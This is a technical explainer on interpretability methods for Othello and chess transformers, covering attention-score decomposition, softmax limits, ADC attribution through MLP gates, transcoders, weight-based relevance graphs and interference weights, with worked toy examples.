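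Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, propose a more compact expansion. They decompose $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ into pairs of singular vectors, with one direction for the destination and one for the source. Each destination direction interacts only with its partner, so the number of terms can't exceed the width of the head. In a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions, they trained a head to attend when one feature was present at the destination and another at the source. The head's main pair of singular vectors lined up with those two features. They found indirect evidence of the same alignment in GPT-2 and Pythia. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also splits each score into pairs, but its units are components of the model's weights. Either approach would avoid training a dictionary, but neither paper tests its approach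 on Othello or chess.

### What softmax hides

Every version of this decomposition explains a score, and the head acts on weights. Softmax computes the weight from the scores of all the source tokens together:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

If one move has an attention score of 3 and the only other available move has a score of 0, the first gets 95% of the attention. If the other move's score rises to 4, the first gets only 27%, although its own score and the feature pairs behind it haven't changed. A list of those pairs can't fully explain why one move got more attention than another, because that also depends on the other move's score. He and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method.

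Some of the largest terms in an attention score may have no effect on where the head attends. A term that pairs a destination feature with the key bias has the same value for every source token, so it cancels in the softmax.

Comparing two tokens is still possible, since the logarithm of the ratio between their weights is just the difference between their scores:

$$\ln \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{im}} = s_{ij} - s_{im}$$

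This difference is also a sum of pair terms, and the shared terms cancel. But it compares only two tokens, and on move 30 a head can attend to 30. An explanation of the whole pattern would have to cover all 30 tokens and include the features that keep attention away from most of them.

In the chess network BT4, pairs of features from two squares can explain only part of a score, because smolgen supplies the rest.

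### A head that attends to the opponent's moves

In the small Othello model, head 0 of layer 1 attends to the opponent's moves. He et al. decomposed one of its high scores, from token 14 to token 13. The token numbering seems to start at zero, so token 14 is a black move and token 13 a white one. At token 13, the most important components were the position embedding and two features from layer 0, L0M847 and L0A659, all of which indicate a white move. At token 14, they were the position embedding and L0A195, which indicate a black move. The head appears to compare the colours of the two players, much like the invented score $-4\,c_i c_j$.

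This case is more general than that of L2A474, because the head shows the same pattern on most inputs. It is also an easier problem. The players normally alternate, so a token's position is enough to tell who made the move. Position embeddings are part of the architecture and would appear in the decomposition even without a trained dictionary. The dictionary features show that layer 0 also writes the colour to the stream. In a game where one player had to pass, position would no longer determine colour, but He and colleagues don't report such a test.

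Heads like this are common in Othello models. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes "mine" and "theirs" heads in an eight-layer model, along with heads that favour the first or the last move. "Mine" and "theirs" heads appear even in a one-layer model. In the eight-layer model, early heads attend to moves from the whole game, while later heads attend mostly to the most recent moves. Comparing colours can explain why a head attends more to the opponent's moves than to the player's own, but not why the head attends more to token 13 than to token 11, since White played both.

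The two Othello cases also show that the OV and QK circuits may have little in common. The heads copied the ownership of particular squares to L2A474, whereas where head 0 of layer 1 attended depended on the colour of the player. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* likewise warns that, in language models, the features that matter for what a head copies need not be those that determine where it attends. He and colleagues rely on attention patterns alone for heads 2 and 5, so a full account of L2A474 would need a separate QK analysis of those heads.

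### When one job is spread over several heads

L2A474 was easy to trace because one head dominated each edge. According to the attention superposition hypothesis, this is often not the case, because a model may spread one function over several heads and give one head several functions. He et al. found an example in layer 0 of the same Othello model, where heads 6 and 7 both contribute to the feature L0A629, while two other features in the same circuit depend on head 7 alone. Explaining L0A629 requires interpreting both heads' attention patterns together, and head 7's pattern also reflects its other functions.

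He, Wang and colleagues designed Lorsa for this situation. A researcher can divide a Lorsa head's activation among source tokens using a single attention pattern. Doing the same for a feature from an ordinary autoencoder on the layer's output requires adding up several heads with different patterns.

To find out how common attention superposition is, they counted how many of the original heads in the language model Pythia-160M it took to account for 90% of each Lorsa head. About half of the Lorsa heads needed only one, about a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. The main text of the paper gives a lower figure, about 25%, for units spread over several heads. Even at 25%, examples like L0A629 would be fairly common, at least in language models.

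Lorsa doesn't remove the difficulties with the QK circuit. Its heads still use softmax, so a high score doesn't explain why one token received more attention than another. He, Wang and colleagues also removed features to measure their influence on the shared QK circuits, so this measurement isn't patch-free.

A Lorsa head's attention may also differ from the original model's. When He, Wang and colleagues fixed Lorsa's QK weights to those of the original model, the unexplained share of the output's variance rose from 11.3% to 12.4%. They conclude that Lorsa learns something that the original QK weights don't contain. This may be a better description of a function that several heads share, but it also means that a Lorsa head can attend to tokens for reasons that have no role in the original model.

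Lorsa has been applied to a chess model, BT4, but not to an Othello model. Lin and colleagues measured the edges between BT4's features by steering, so their circuits aren't patch-free either.

### Adding attention to attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic built attribution graphs for language models that, like He and colleagues' circuits, connected features with linear edges and treated attention patterns as constants. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this made the graphs useless for many prompts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph correctly showed a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it didn't explain why the model attended to that word.

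Their remedy has two parts. They decompose attention scores into feature pairs, as in the Othello work, with explicit terms for biases and reconstruction errors. They also calculate how much of each edge in the graph passes through each head, so that they know which scores are worth explaining. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, with activations $a$ and decoder vectors $v$, head $h$ carries

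$$a_s\, a_t\, (v_t^{\top} W^h_O W^h_V v_s)\, A^h$$

This closely resembles the OV formula above, except that it uses the target's decoder vector where He and colleagues use its encoder vector.

An edge can be divided among heads only if it passes through a single attention layer. Between features several layers apart, information can travel through chains of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing autoencoders on the residual stream after every layer and tracing only between neighbouring layers. With this placement, however, their edges through MLPs are no longer linear. They also tried placing autoencoders on attention outputs, as He and colleagues did, but the reconstruction errors accumulated over the layers until they dominated the results. The dense Othello dictionaries reconstruct their layers almost perfectly,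 so this problem should be much milder there.

For "Aunt Sally", the important heads attended to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only inside the QK circuits of the selected heads. The model then predicted generic aunts' names. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

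Another of their examples shows why it matters which head carries an edge. When they asked the model whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red, both answers drew on many of the same "banana" features, but different sets of heads carried them. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and the other when it doesn't. Similarly, in the Othello case, a disc's ownership stays the same if head 5 copies it and reverses if head 2 does.

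Kamath and colleagues compute feature pairs for every source token, including pairs that lower a score, so the information about why the other tokens got less attention is available. But they don't solve the softmax problem, because they have no automatic way to pick out the important negative pairs and must look for them by hand. Their case studies all use Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they didn't try the method on a game model. The search by hand would be much shorter in Othello, where a game has at most 60 moves, and researchers could use the rules to check whether the tokens that got less attention held anything the model needed.

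## Tracing features through MLP layers

Attention can copy facts from one move to another, but recognizing that a disc has flipped requires an MLP layer to combine facts about several squares in a line. Once the attention weights are fixed, an attention layer is linear, so each upstream feature has an exact share of the output. In an MLP, each neuron applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs, so its output doesn't divide neatly among them.

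A ReLU neuron that receives 3 from feature A and −2 from feature B outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. On its own, A would produce 3 and B would produce 0, for a total of 3. If we instead measure each feature by the output lost when we remove it, A contributes 1 and B contributes −2, for a total of −1. Neither total equals the actual output of 1, so any method has to choose a rule for dividing that output between the features.

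### Holding the gates fixed

He et al. chose a rule called Approximate Direct Contribution (ADC), which works for any activation function of the form $z\,\sigma(z)$, where a neuron's input $z$ is multiplied by a gate $\sigma(z)$. For ReLU, the gate is 1 when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. For GELU and SiLU, two common alternatives, the gate rises smoothly from 0 to 1. ADC takes each gate's value from the recorded run and treats it as a constant, which makes the rest of the MLP linear. In the example above, the gate is 1, so A's ADC is 3 and B's is −2, and they add up to the real output.

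For a feature $Y$ in the dictionary of an MLP's output, the contribution of upstream feature $k$ is

$$\mathrm{ADC}_k = e_Y^{\top} W_{\text{out}}\big(W_{\text{in}} f_k d_k \odot \sigma(z)\big)$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the MLP's two weight matrices, $\sigma(z)$ lists the gates of all the neurons and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The same quantity is a sum over neurons:

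$$\mathrm{ADC}_k = f_k \sum_n \,(e_Y \cdot w^{\text{out}}_n)\;\sigma(z_n)\;(w^{\text{in}}_n \cdot d_k)$$

For each neuron $n$, the first factor is the neuron's effect on $Y$, the middle factor is its gate, and the last factor is how strongly feature $k$ drives it.

Here is an invented MLP with three ReLU neurons, two upstream features and no biases:

| Neuron | From A | From B | Total input | Gate | Effect on Y per unit | ADC of A | ADC of B |
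|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Sum | | | | | | 2.5 | 0 |

The MLP contributes 3 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 2.5 to $Y$, which equals the sum of the two ADCs. If we remove A and rerun the MLP, the value falls to 0, which agrees with A's ADC of 2.5. But it also falls to 0 if we remove B, whose ADC is 0, because neuron 2 then turns on and subtracts 2.

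He et al. acknowledge this weakness. A feature can raise $Y$ by activating neurons that increase it or by suppressing neurons that decrease it, and ADC is much better at detecting the first. It detects partial suppression, such as A's effect on neuron 3, but counts no contributions through a gate that has closed completely.

With ReLU, ADC is the same as multiplying a feature's strength by the gradient, because ReLU's slope equals its gate. With GELU and SiLU, the two can differ even in sign. Suppose a SiLU neuron has a total input of −2, of which one feature supplies +1. The gate is about 0.12, so the feature's share of the neuron's output is +0.12. But removing the feature raises the output from −0.24 to −0.14, so the feature was lowering it by 0.10, consistent with the negative gradient at −2. The numbers are small because the gate is nearly closed, but as with the frozen LayerNorm, a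 feature's share of the recorded value may not predict the effect of removing it.

### How the model notices a flipped disc

He and colleagues used ADC to explain L1M379, a feature from the second MLP layer. In the board-state circuit of the last section, this feature marks c-3 and d-4 as "mine" just after White plays b-4 on move 8 and flips c-3.

An MLP works on one token at a time, so everything that L1M reads must already be in the residual stream at move 8. The three upstream features with the largest ADC all come from L0A, the first attention layer, and each retrieves one of the last three moves. (The names of the squares follow the paper's main text. The caption of the diagram that shows this flip gives columns one lower, probably because the drawn board numbers its columns from zero.)

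```
     2  3  4
 b   .  .  W     move 8, White
 c   .  B  .     move 7, Black (now flips)
 d   W  .  .     move 6, White
```

Attention heads in layer 0 copy the three moves to the current token and add whether each disc is "mine" or "theirs". The layer 1 MLP (L1M) then combines the three features to indicate that c-3 has changed colour. He and colleagues describe this step as an AND, as does Anthropic in its notes on the paper.

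The circuit matches the rule of the game, since a flip needs one of the player's own discs at each end and an opposing disc between them. Anthropic's team point out that a transformer with $L$ layers can do only about $2L$ steps in sequence, whereas replaying the game one move at a time, the obvious way to track the board, takes as many steps as there are moves. The small Othello model can do about 12 steps and a game can last 60 moves, so the model must have learned a more parallel algorithm. Here it finds the flip on move 8 in its fourth step.

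This speed probably makes the circuit less reliable. The first attention layer reads only the embeddings of moves and positions, which encode who played on each square but not whether the disc has flipped since. The circuit therefore seems to substitute "White played d-2" for "d-2 is white". In this game both were true. If Black's move 7 had flipped d-2, the same three features might well have been active, but c-3 would not have flipped along this diagonal. The model would then need something else, perhaps a feature for recent flips, to keep L1M379 from marking c-3 as "mine". He et al. don't report what happens on such boards, although the rules make them easy to find.

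The three features also explain only half of the label, because the diagonal is unrelated to d-4. Describing L1M as an AND is plausible, but ADC can't establish that it is one, as the toy gates below show.

### How often ADC agrees with patching

To check ADC more broadly, He and colleagues compared it with direct patching, which removes one upstream feature from the MLP's input and reruns only that MLP. They sampled 10 input sequences and took the three most active features in each of the six MLP layers, 180 features in total. For each one, they listed the five most important upstream features according to each method and computed the intersection over union, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either list. The average was 0.68.

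If two lists of five share four features, the ratio is 4/6, or 0.67, so the typical agreement is about four out of five. Two random lists of five would usually share no features, even in the first layer, which has the fewest candidates, with an average of at least 60 active features. The ratio may understate the agreement, because these dictionaries contain many near-duplicates and the two methods could pick different copies of the same feature.

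The mean of 0.68 can also hide serious failures, since it would be the same if the lists were identical for 57% of the features and shared only two items for the other 43%. The comparison ignores the order of the top five, the size of their contributions and everything ranked below them, so it can't show whether they explain most of a feature's activation. The sample also favours ADC, because strongly active features are likely to have open gates behind them. Nor does the overlap fall when both methods miss the same cause.

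With ReLU, patching and ADC give the same number unless removing a feature pushes some neuron's pre-activation across zero, which changes its gate.

More evidence comes from language models, where researchers have since used the same rule for GELU and SiLU. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that holding the gate fixed is equivalent to an older rule that passes all the credit for a neuron's output back to its input. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested a method that includes this rule, using 100 pairs of sentences in which the model has to work out who received an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the method's scores correlated at 0.956 with full activation patching, compared with 0.006 for ordinary gradients. The method also freezes attention weights and the LayerNorm denominator, so we don't know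 how much of the improvement comes from the gates. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and found that it picked out influential neurons better than integrated gradients, a slower method that averages gradients over many intermediate activations.

### Two toy gates

An AND gate shows what a large ADC can and can't tell us. Let a neuron compute ReLU(a + b + c − 2.5), where each input is 0 or 1. It is active only when all three inputs are on, much like the flip circuit. Compare it with a neuron that simply adds the inputs:

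| With a = b = c = 1 | ReLU(a + b + c − 2.5) | ReLU(a + b + c) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.5 | 3 |
| ADC of each input | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the constant | −2.5 | 0 |
| Fall in output if one input is removed | 0.5 | 1 |

The inputs have the same ADCs in both cases, although one neuron needs all three inputs and the other responds to any of them. For the AND gate, each input's ADC is twice the entire output, but removing any one input lowers the output by only 0.5 because the output can't go below zero. The two neurons differ in the constant, which a list of the top contributing features leaves out. Establishing that L1M379 depends on an AND would require removing the three features one at a time, or looking at boards where only two of them are active.

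An OR gate is harder. He and colleagues consider the form 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), which equals 1 if either input is on. The inputs act by silencing a neuron that would otherwise cancel the constant 1:

| Inputs that are on | Output | ADC of a | ADC of b | Output after removing a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ADC is zero for both inputs in both rows, and the constant accounts for the whole output. (In the second row the neuron's input is exactly 0, where we take the gate to be closed. Doubling the weights on a and b would close it without relying on that convention.)

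He et al. write that neither their method, ADC, nor patching can identify both features in an OR gate. This is right for the first row, where removing either input alone changes nothing because the other is enough. But it is too pessimistic about patching in the second row, where removing a changes the output from 1 to 0 and so identifies it. ADC is therefore worse than patching whenever only one input is on. Patching could also handle the first row by removing both inputs together, although testing every pair of features would take far more computation.

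This matters for Othello because legality is an OR over line patterns. Each move in the training games is a uniformly random choice among the legal moves, so a square with two line patterns should get the same logit as a square with one. A network that only added up the evidence from each line would score the first square too high, so it needs something to stop the score from rising, as the toy OR gate does. We don't know that Othello-GPT uses this form, but we would expect ADC to have this problem with legal-move features. Many legal squares have just one line pattern, which corresponds to the second row of the table.

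He and colleagues report one case in which tracing failed to explain a feature's activation. When they traced L4M319, a feature in the fifth MLP layer, the largest contributors were the decoder biases of the L4A and L3M dictionaries. A decoder bias is a constant that a dictionary adds to every reconstruction, so this result doesn't show which facts about the board activated the feature. The researchers conjecture that a neuron behind L4M319 implements an OR gate, but the trace alone doesn't prove this, because any feature that is active by default until something suppresses it would produce a similar trace. Patching L4M319's inputs on boards where few candidate causes are present could help distinguish these explanations.

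They think such cases are uncommon. A feature that depends entirely on silenced neurons can only be as active as the constants allow, so strong activations must involve some neurons that upstream features switched on. They found that most MLP features had readable decompositions to which decoder biases contributed little. But they don't give a count, and a readable decomposition can still omit a cause that works by suppression.

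### What a transcoder changes

A transcoder avoids the gates by replacing the MLP with sparse features that read the residual stream directly. An edge into one of these features is the upstream feature's strength times a fixed dot product, with no sum over neurons. Ge and colleagues describe ADC as a linear approximation and say transcoders need no such approximation once attention is fixed. They also expect the edges to carry over between inputs, so if a major contributor to a feature is active on another input, the feature should usually be active again, unless a contributor with a negative edge now counteracts it.

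ADC attributes a feature's activation on one input, and Dunefsky and colleagues point out that such an attribution can't show what else would have activated the feature. A disc on c-3 can flip along its row, its column or either diagonal, but the trace of L1M379 shows only one of these. A transcoder's fixed edges could in principle show the others too.

Transcoders also make AND gates easier to recognize, because each feature has a single threshold, its encoder bias, which we can compare directly with the contributions. OR gates are harder to represent because a single ReLU feature can't level off. ReLU(a + b) is 2 when both inputs are on, so the transcoder needs a second feature to correct it. If that feature represents "neither a nor b" and writes in the opposite direction, it is inactive whenever the OR is true, so it won't appear in a graph of active features.

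Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much such graphs miss when they hold the set of active features fixed, using pairs of autoencoders on neighbouring layers of small Pythia language models. With Top-$K$ autoencoders, removing one upstream feature changed which downstream features were active in 74–89% of cases, and the features that became active or inactive accounted for most of the change. With ReLU autoencoders, some feature crossed zero in 69% of cases, but these crossings accounted for only about 5% of the squared change. The results differ because a ReLU feature starts from zero when it becomes active, whereas a Top-$K$ feature jumps straight to the cutoff. If transcoders behave the same way, holding the active set fixed is a bigger concern for the Top-$K$ transcoders of the chess network BT4 than it would be for ReLU transcoders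 of an Othello model.

The larger problem is that a transcoder's edges are exact for the transcoder but not necessarily for the MLP. The part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to predict is reconstruction error. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) includes this error in its circuits as separate nodes and calculates each node's direct effect on later features, so a reader can see how much is missing. But nobody can trace an error node back to the features that caused it. ADC uses the MLP's real neurons, so it introduces no such error inside the MLP, although the dictionaries on either side may still have errors.

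A transcoder's error also doesn't show whether it computes its output the same way as the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested this by comparing Jacobians, the matrices that describe how each output coordinate responds to a small change in each input coordinate. In one layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all the agreement came from transcoder features that closely copied a single neuron. The remaining features together had a similarity of about 0.05.

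If this also holds for game models, a transcoder circuit could look cleaner than an ADC circuit while describing the MLP less accurately. Othello models might differ, since their features are much denser than a language model's and their MLPs are tiny. Each MLP in the small Othello model has only 128 inputs and 128 outputs, so a researcher could easily settle the question by computing both Jacobians in full on thousands of boards.

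## Reading circuits from the weights alone

A traced circuit explains one board, so the trace of L1M379 shows only one of the lines along which c-3 can flip. A researcher could collect traces from many games, but they might still miss an important case. Another approach is to draw one graph of how the weights connect the features, without using any games.

With transcoders, reading circuits from the weights alone takes little extra work. An upstream feature's contribution to a downstream feature is its activation times a dot product. The dot product is the same on every board, so we can use it as the strength of a permanent edge between the two features.

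Dunefsky and colleagues use the same idea to work out, without looking at any text, what a feature responds to. They take the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which they call a de-embedding. For one feature in GPT-2's first MLP layer, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests it responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

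Ge and colleagues derive fixed coefficients for attention as well, but the circuits they present are for particular inputs. They acknowledge that these circuits may not generalise and leave more general ones to future work.

### A relevance graph for 6×6 Othello

One researcher built a graph of this kind for a whole Othello model and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. The game was 6×6 Othello, which has 32 possible moves instead of 60. The model had three layers, a width of 128 and about 600,000 parameters, and its top-ranked move was legal 99.3% of the time.

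The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the joined head outputs of each attention layer, and transcoders on each MLP and LayerNorm. Each of these 12 dictionaries recovered at least 94% of the loss, where 100% means that the model predicts as well with the dictionary's output as with the real one. The longest paths through the graph pass through all 12, so even small errors could add up.

He et al. handled LayerNorm by recording its denominator on the board they were tracing, but a graph for all boards has no recorded value to use. Transcoders that imitate LayerNorm are an unusual way to avoid this problem. The researcher does not strongly claim that the approach makes sense, and reports only an impression that it made feature directions more similar across layers.

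Each edge has a relevance $R(f,u)$, which estimates how much upstream feature $u$ matters to feature $f$. Here $e$ and $d$ are encoder and decoder vectors, and hats mark vectors scaled to length 1:

| Target feature $f$ | Upstream features it can have | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | those of the LayerNorm just before it | $\hat e_f \cdot \hat d_u$ |
| Attention | those of the LayerNorm just before it | $d_f \cdot (W_V\, d_u)$ |
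| LayerNorm | embeddings and MLP features from any earlier point | $\hat e_f \cdot \hat d_u$ |
| LayerNorm | attention features from any earlier point | $\hat e_f \cdot (W_O\, d_u)$ |

The attention formula uses the target's decoder vector because a head's output is a weighted average of value vectors. The researcher reasoned that if the upstream features account for the whole residual stream, their value vectors should account for the head's output too. The method splits each attention feature into one node per head, which the researcher thinks probably weakened the scores of features that several heads compute together.

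To find a circuit for a move, the researcher started at its logit and worked backwards to the tokens, building a tree of features. At each MLP or LayerNorm feature, they kept the upstream features with the most positive and most negative relevance. At each attention feature, they kept the two with the highest relevance, reasoning that attention does not pass on negative features. This reasoning is doubtful because the dot product can be negative even though attention weights can't. An upstream feature can therefore lower an attention feature's activation, and the tree leaves such features out.

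Because the vectors are scaled to length 1, a low relevance may mean only that an MLP feature combines many upstream features. If the feature depends equally on $n$ upstream features with perpendicular directions, each can have a relevance of at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1 for a single input and 0.5 for four.

### How the model recognises that A1 is legal

The worked example is A1, a corner square. Two features of the second MLP layer, m1f145 and m1f154, each represent a line pattern that makes A1 legal. (In these names, m1 is the MLP in layer 1, counting from 0, and the last number identifies the feature.) In the diagrams, T is an opposing disc ("theirs"), M is one of the player's own ("mine"), a dot is an empty square and a dash is a square that doesn't matter:

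```
      m1f145               m1f154

     1  2  3              1  2  3
 A   .  T  M          A   .  -  -
 B   -  -  -          B   T  -  -
 C   -  -  -          C   M  -  -
```

Earlier features supply the three facts m1f145 depends on: A1 is empty, A2 is theirs and A3 is mine. The researcher describes this as gathering evidence, in which the model combines facts it already represents confidently, such as whether a square is empty, into larger patterns.

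Both patterns feed into LN2l2f256, a feature of the LayerNorm before the last MLP. It is active on boards where A1 is legal in general, so the researcher calls it a union feature. Its two most relevant positive inputs, m1f145 and m1f154, have roughly equal relevance, which is a good sign because the rules treat rows and columns alike. Its two most negative inputs, m1f759 and an attention feature from layer 0, mark A1 as occupied. All four inputs agree with the rules. The tree kept only two positive inputs, so it leaves out other lines that a complete A1 circuit would need, such as the diagonal through B2 and C3.

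The researcher computed these edges without using any boards, but labelled each feature by averaging the positions, from a sample of games, on which it was active. A graph for all inputs is readable only if most of its nodes have labels like these. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) reports that labels get harder to find with depth. Zhang trained transcoders on a six-layer model of the same 6×6 game and tried to predict when each feature was active from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the game. This worked almost perfectly for 58.1% of the features in the first layer but only 1.8% in the last. Zhang considers complete circuit tracing in that model an open problem, since a single unlabelled feature can make a circuit unreadable. The A1 tree starts from the end of the network, where clear labels may be hardest to find.

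### A feature that lowers the logit of a legal move

The strongest path back from the A1 logit, ignoring signs, goes through m2f683 in the last MLP, then the union feature, then m1f145. Like the union feature, m2f683 is active when A1 is legal, except on the last move of the game, when m2f683 is inactive. But the direction it writes has a cosine similarity below −0.95 with the direction that raises A1's logit, so it makes the model less likely to choose A1. The researcher found similar inhibitory features for the other moves they examined.

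The model predicts legal moves well, so other features must raise the logit by more than m2f683 lowers it. The researcher guesses that inhibitory features even out the probabilities in the middle of the game, when there are usually more legal moves. The model might do this by counting the legal moves, but the researcher thinks it has more likely learned how many to expect from the position in the move list. The researcher didn't test either possibility.

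The guess that inhibitory features make the split between legal moves more even assumes that they subtract more from the higher logit. Suppose two legal moves have logits of 5 and 7, so that softmax divides the probability between them 12% to 88%. If inhibitory features subtract 3 from both logits, the split doesn't change, and only illegal moves gain probability.

It might do so if m2f683 were more active on boards where several lines make A1 legal. It would then stop the score from growing with each extra line, as an OR over line patterns requires. This would also fit the feature being inactive on the last move, when there is only one legal move and so no scores to even out. An easy test would be to compare its activation on boards with one such line and boards with two.

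### Features that are never active together

A relevance graph has an edge between every allowed pair of features, including pairs that never occur on the same board. The rules of Othello make many such pairs impossible. For example, a move is legal only on an empty square, so if the labels are accurate, "A1 is theirs" and "A1 is legal" are never active at the same token. The weights still define a relevance between these two features, but its size doesn't show whether the edge matters.

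Here is an invented example. A pattern feature should be active when A1 is empty, A2 is theirs and A3 is mine. On the board in question A2 and A3 are right but A1 is theirs, so the feature should be off. A2 and A3 each contribute 1, and the feature is active if its total input exceeds a threshold:

| Weight from "A1 is empty" | Threshold | Weight from "A1 is theirs" | Total with that weight | Total without it | What the weight does |
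|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | +0.4 | 2.4, off | 2, off | nothing |
| 1 | 2.5 | +0.8 | 2.8, on | 2, off | causes an error |
| 1 | 2.5 | −0.8 | 1.2, off | 2, off | nothing |
| 0 | 1.5 | −0.8 | 1.2, off | 2, on | prevents an error |

The weight of −0.8 is useless in the third row but essential in the fourth. Its importance depends on the threshold and the other inputs, which the relevance of a single edge does not take into account.

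Discarding the edges between features that are never active together would remove the fourth row along with the third. The researcher collected statistics on how often the A1 features are active together, which could be used for such a filter. Anthropic's researchers likewise warn, in an article on attribution graphs in their online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that filtering by co-occurrence misses inhibitory weights, through which one feature consistently prevents another from becoming active. In the A1 circuit, the filter would probably delete both edges from the features that mark A1 as occupied, although these edges may keep the union feature off when the square is taken.

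An attention edge can connect features that are active at different tokens. In He and colleagues' circuit for L2A474, a feature for "c-2 is mine" on Black's move 7 contributed to one for "c-2 is theirs" on White's move 8. The two labels can't both be true at the same token, so a filter that compared features only within a token would delete this edge, which is one of the three main edges in the circuit.

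### Where a head attends

The relevance formula for attention contains no attention weight, so it shows what a head would copy if it attended to a token with a certain feature, but not whether the head ever attends to such a token. Dunefsky and colleagues' formula for tracing through a head therefore includes the attention score on the given input. Ge and colleagues similarly describe their coefficient for what a head copies as an edge under a specific attention pattern.

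A single head in a larger 6×6 model shows how much this can matter. *othello gpt 1* (2025) describes an eight-layer model in which head 5 of layer 2 mainly reports whether D5 is empty. The author used linear probes instead of a dictionary, and read two connections from the head's OV circuit:

| Token the head attends to | What it writes |
|---|---|
| the first token in the game | D5 is empty |
| the token where someone played D5 | D5 is not empty |

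An OV graph contains both edges regardless of the input, although they contradict each other. The QK circuit determines which one applies. Tokens after the first attend strongly to the move D5 if it has already occurred, and otherwise tend to attend to the first token. Together, the two circuits implement a sensible rule that the OV weights alone don't reveal.

The author also read the QK rule from the weights, so attention can be analyzed this way to some extent. But the expected pattern appeared only after the author multiplied the direction for the first token by 10. Unit vectors don't show how strong each feature is in a real game, and the softmax output depends on those strengths. Ge and colleagues' fixed coefficients for pairs of features have the same limitation. They show which pairs raise an attention score, but the attention weight also depends on how active the features are and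 on the scores of all the other tokens.

Even a clear rule in the weights may be of little use to the model. The model had already computed which squares were empty after its first attention layer, and the author couldn't explain why a later head would compute this again for D5. As a next step, the author suggested removing the head to see whether the model got worse.

In an ordinary game, routing involves more than choosing between two tokens. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes attention layers in Othello models as copying each disc's colour from previous moves, but calls this a rough approximation. A relevance graph can include an edge for copying the colour of A2, but it can't show which earlier move supplies that colour on a particular board.

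### Large weights that mean nothing

Some overlap between features is unavoidable when a model has more features than dimensions. In a 128-dimensional space, the largest dot product between a fixed unit vector and a thousand random ones is typically nearly 0.3. A feature with four equally important inputs can have a relevance of at most 0.5 for each, so the gap between a real connection and an accidental one may be small. Trained directions aren't random, so the gap could be wider or narrower in practice. Chance overlaps are larger within a single attention head, which has fewer dimensions.

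Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. These weights affect the model's computation but don't help it, and they may make its predictions worse. In one toy model, which represented 128 features in 16 dimensions, interference weights and useful weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs for single inputs mainly to avoid this problem.

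Another of their toy models resembles Othello more closely. It has two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets never occur together. The trained weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. This is probably because a strong negative weight does no harm when the target feature should be off anyway, since a ReLU outputs zero for any negative input. We should therefore expect large negative edges between incompatible Othello features even where the model doesn't need them. The negative edges into the A1 union feature make sense under the rules, but this alone doesn't prove that the model depends on them.

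Interference also occurs in trained language models. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* rewrote a one-layer model as direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse. But the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were useful and easy to interpret.

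To separate the two kinds, they estimated how much each weight changed the model's predictions over about 537 million tokens. Removing the 70% of weights with the smallest effects raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats. Most weights with large effects were helpful, but some were harmful, and only measuring the change in loss could identify the harmful ones.

They also found large weights that cancel out. A feature for line breaks had its largest positive weights from token positions, but a second path through attention carried almost the opposite signal, and the two added up to a nearly constant value. Anyone who followed only the strongest edge, as the A1 tree does at each step, could misread such a feature as tracking position.

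The A1 logit may have a similar problem. In the eight-layer model, the direction that raises A1's logit overlaps strongly with the directions for "A1 is empty", "B2 is theirs" and "C3 is mine". These are the three parts of the diagonal line pattern, so each is evidence that A1 is legal, but none is enough by itself. The overlap could be a useful shortcut or interference that later layers have to correct. We can't tell which from the weights alone, because it depends on how often the three facts occur together and on what else the model adds to the logit.

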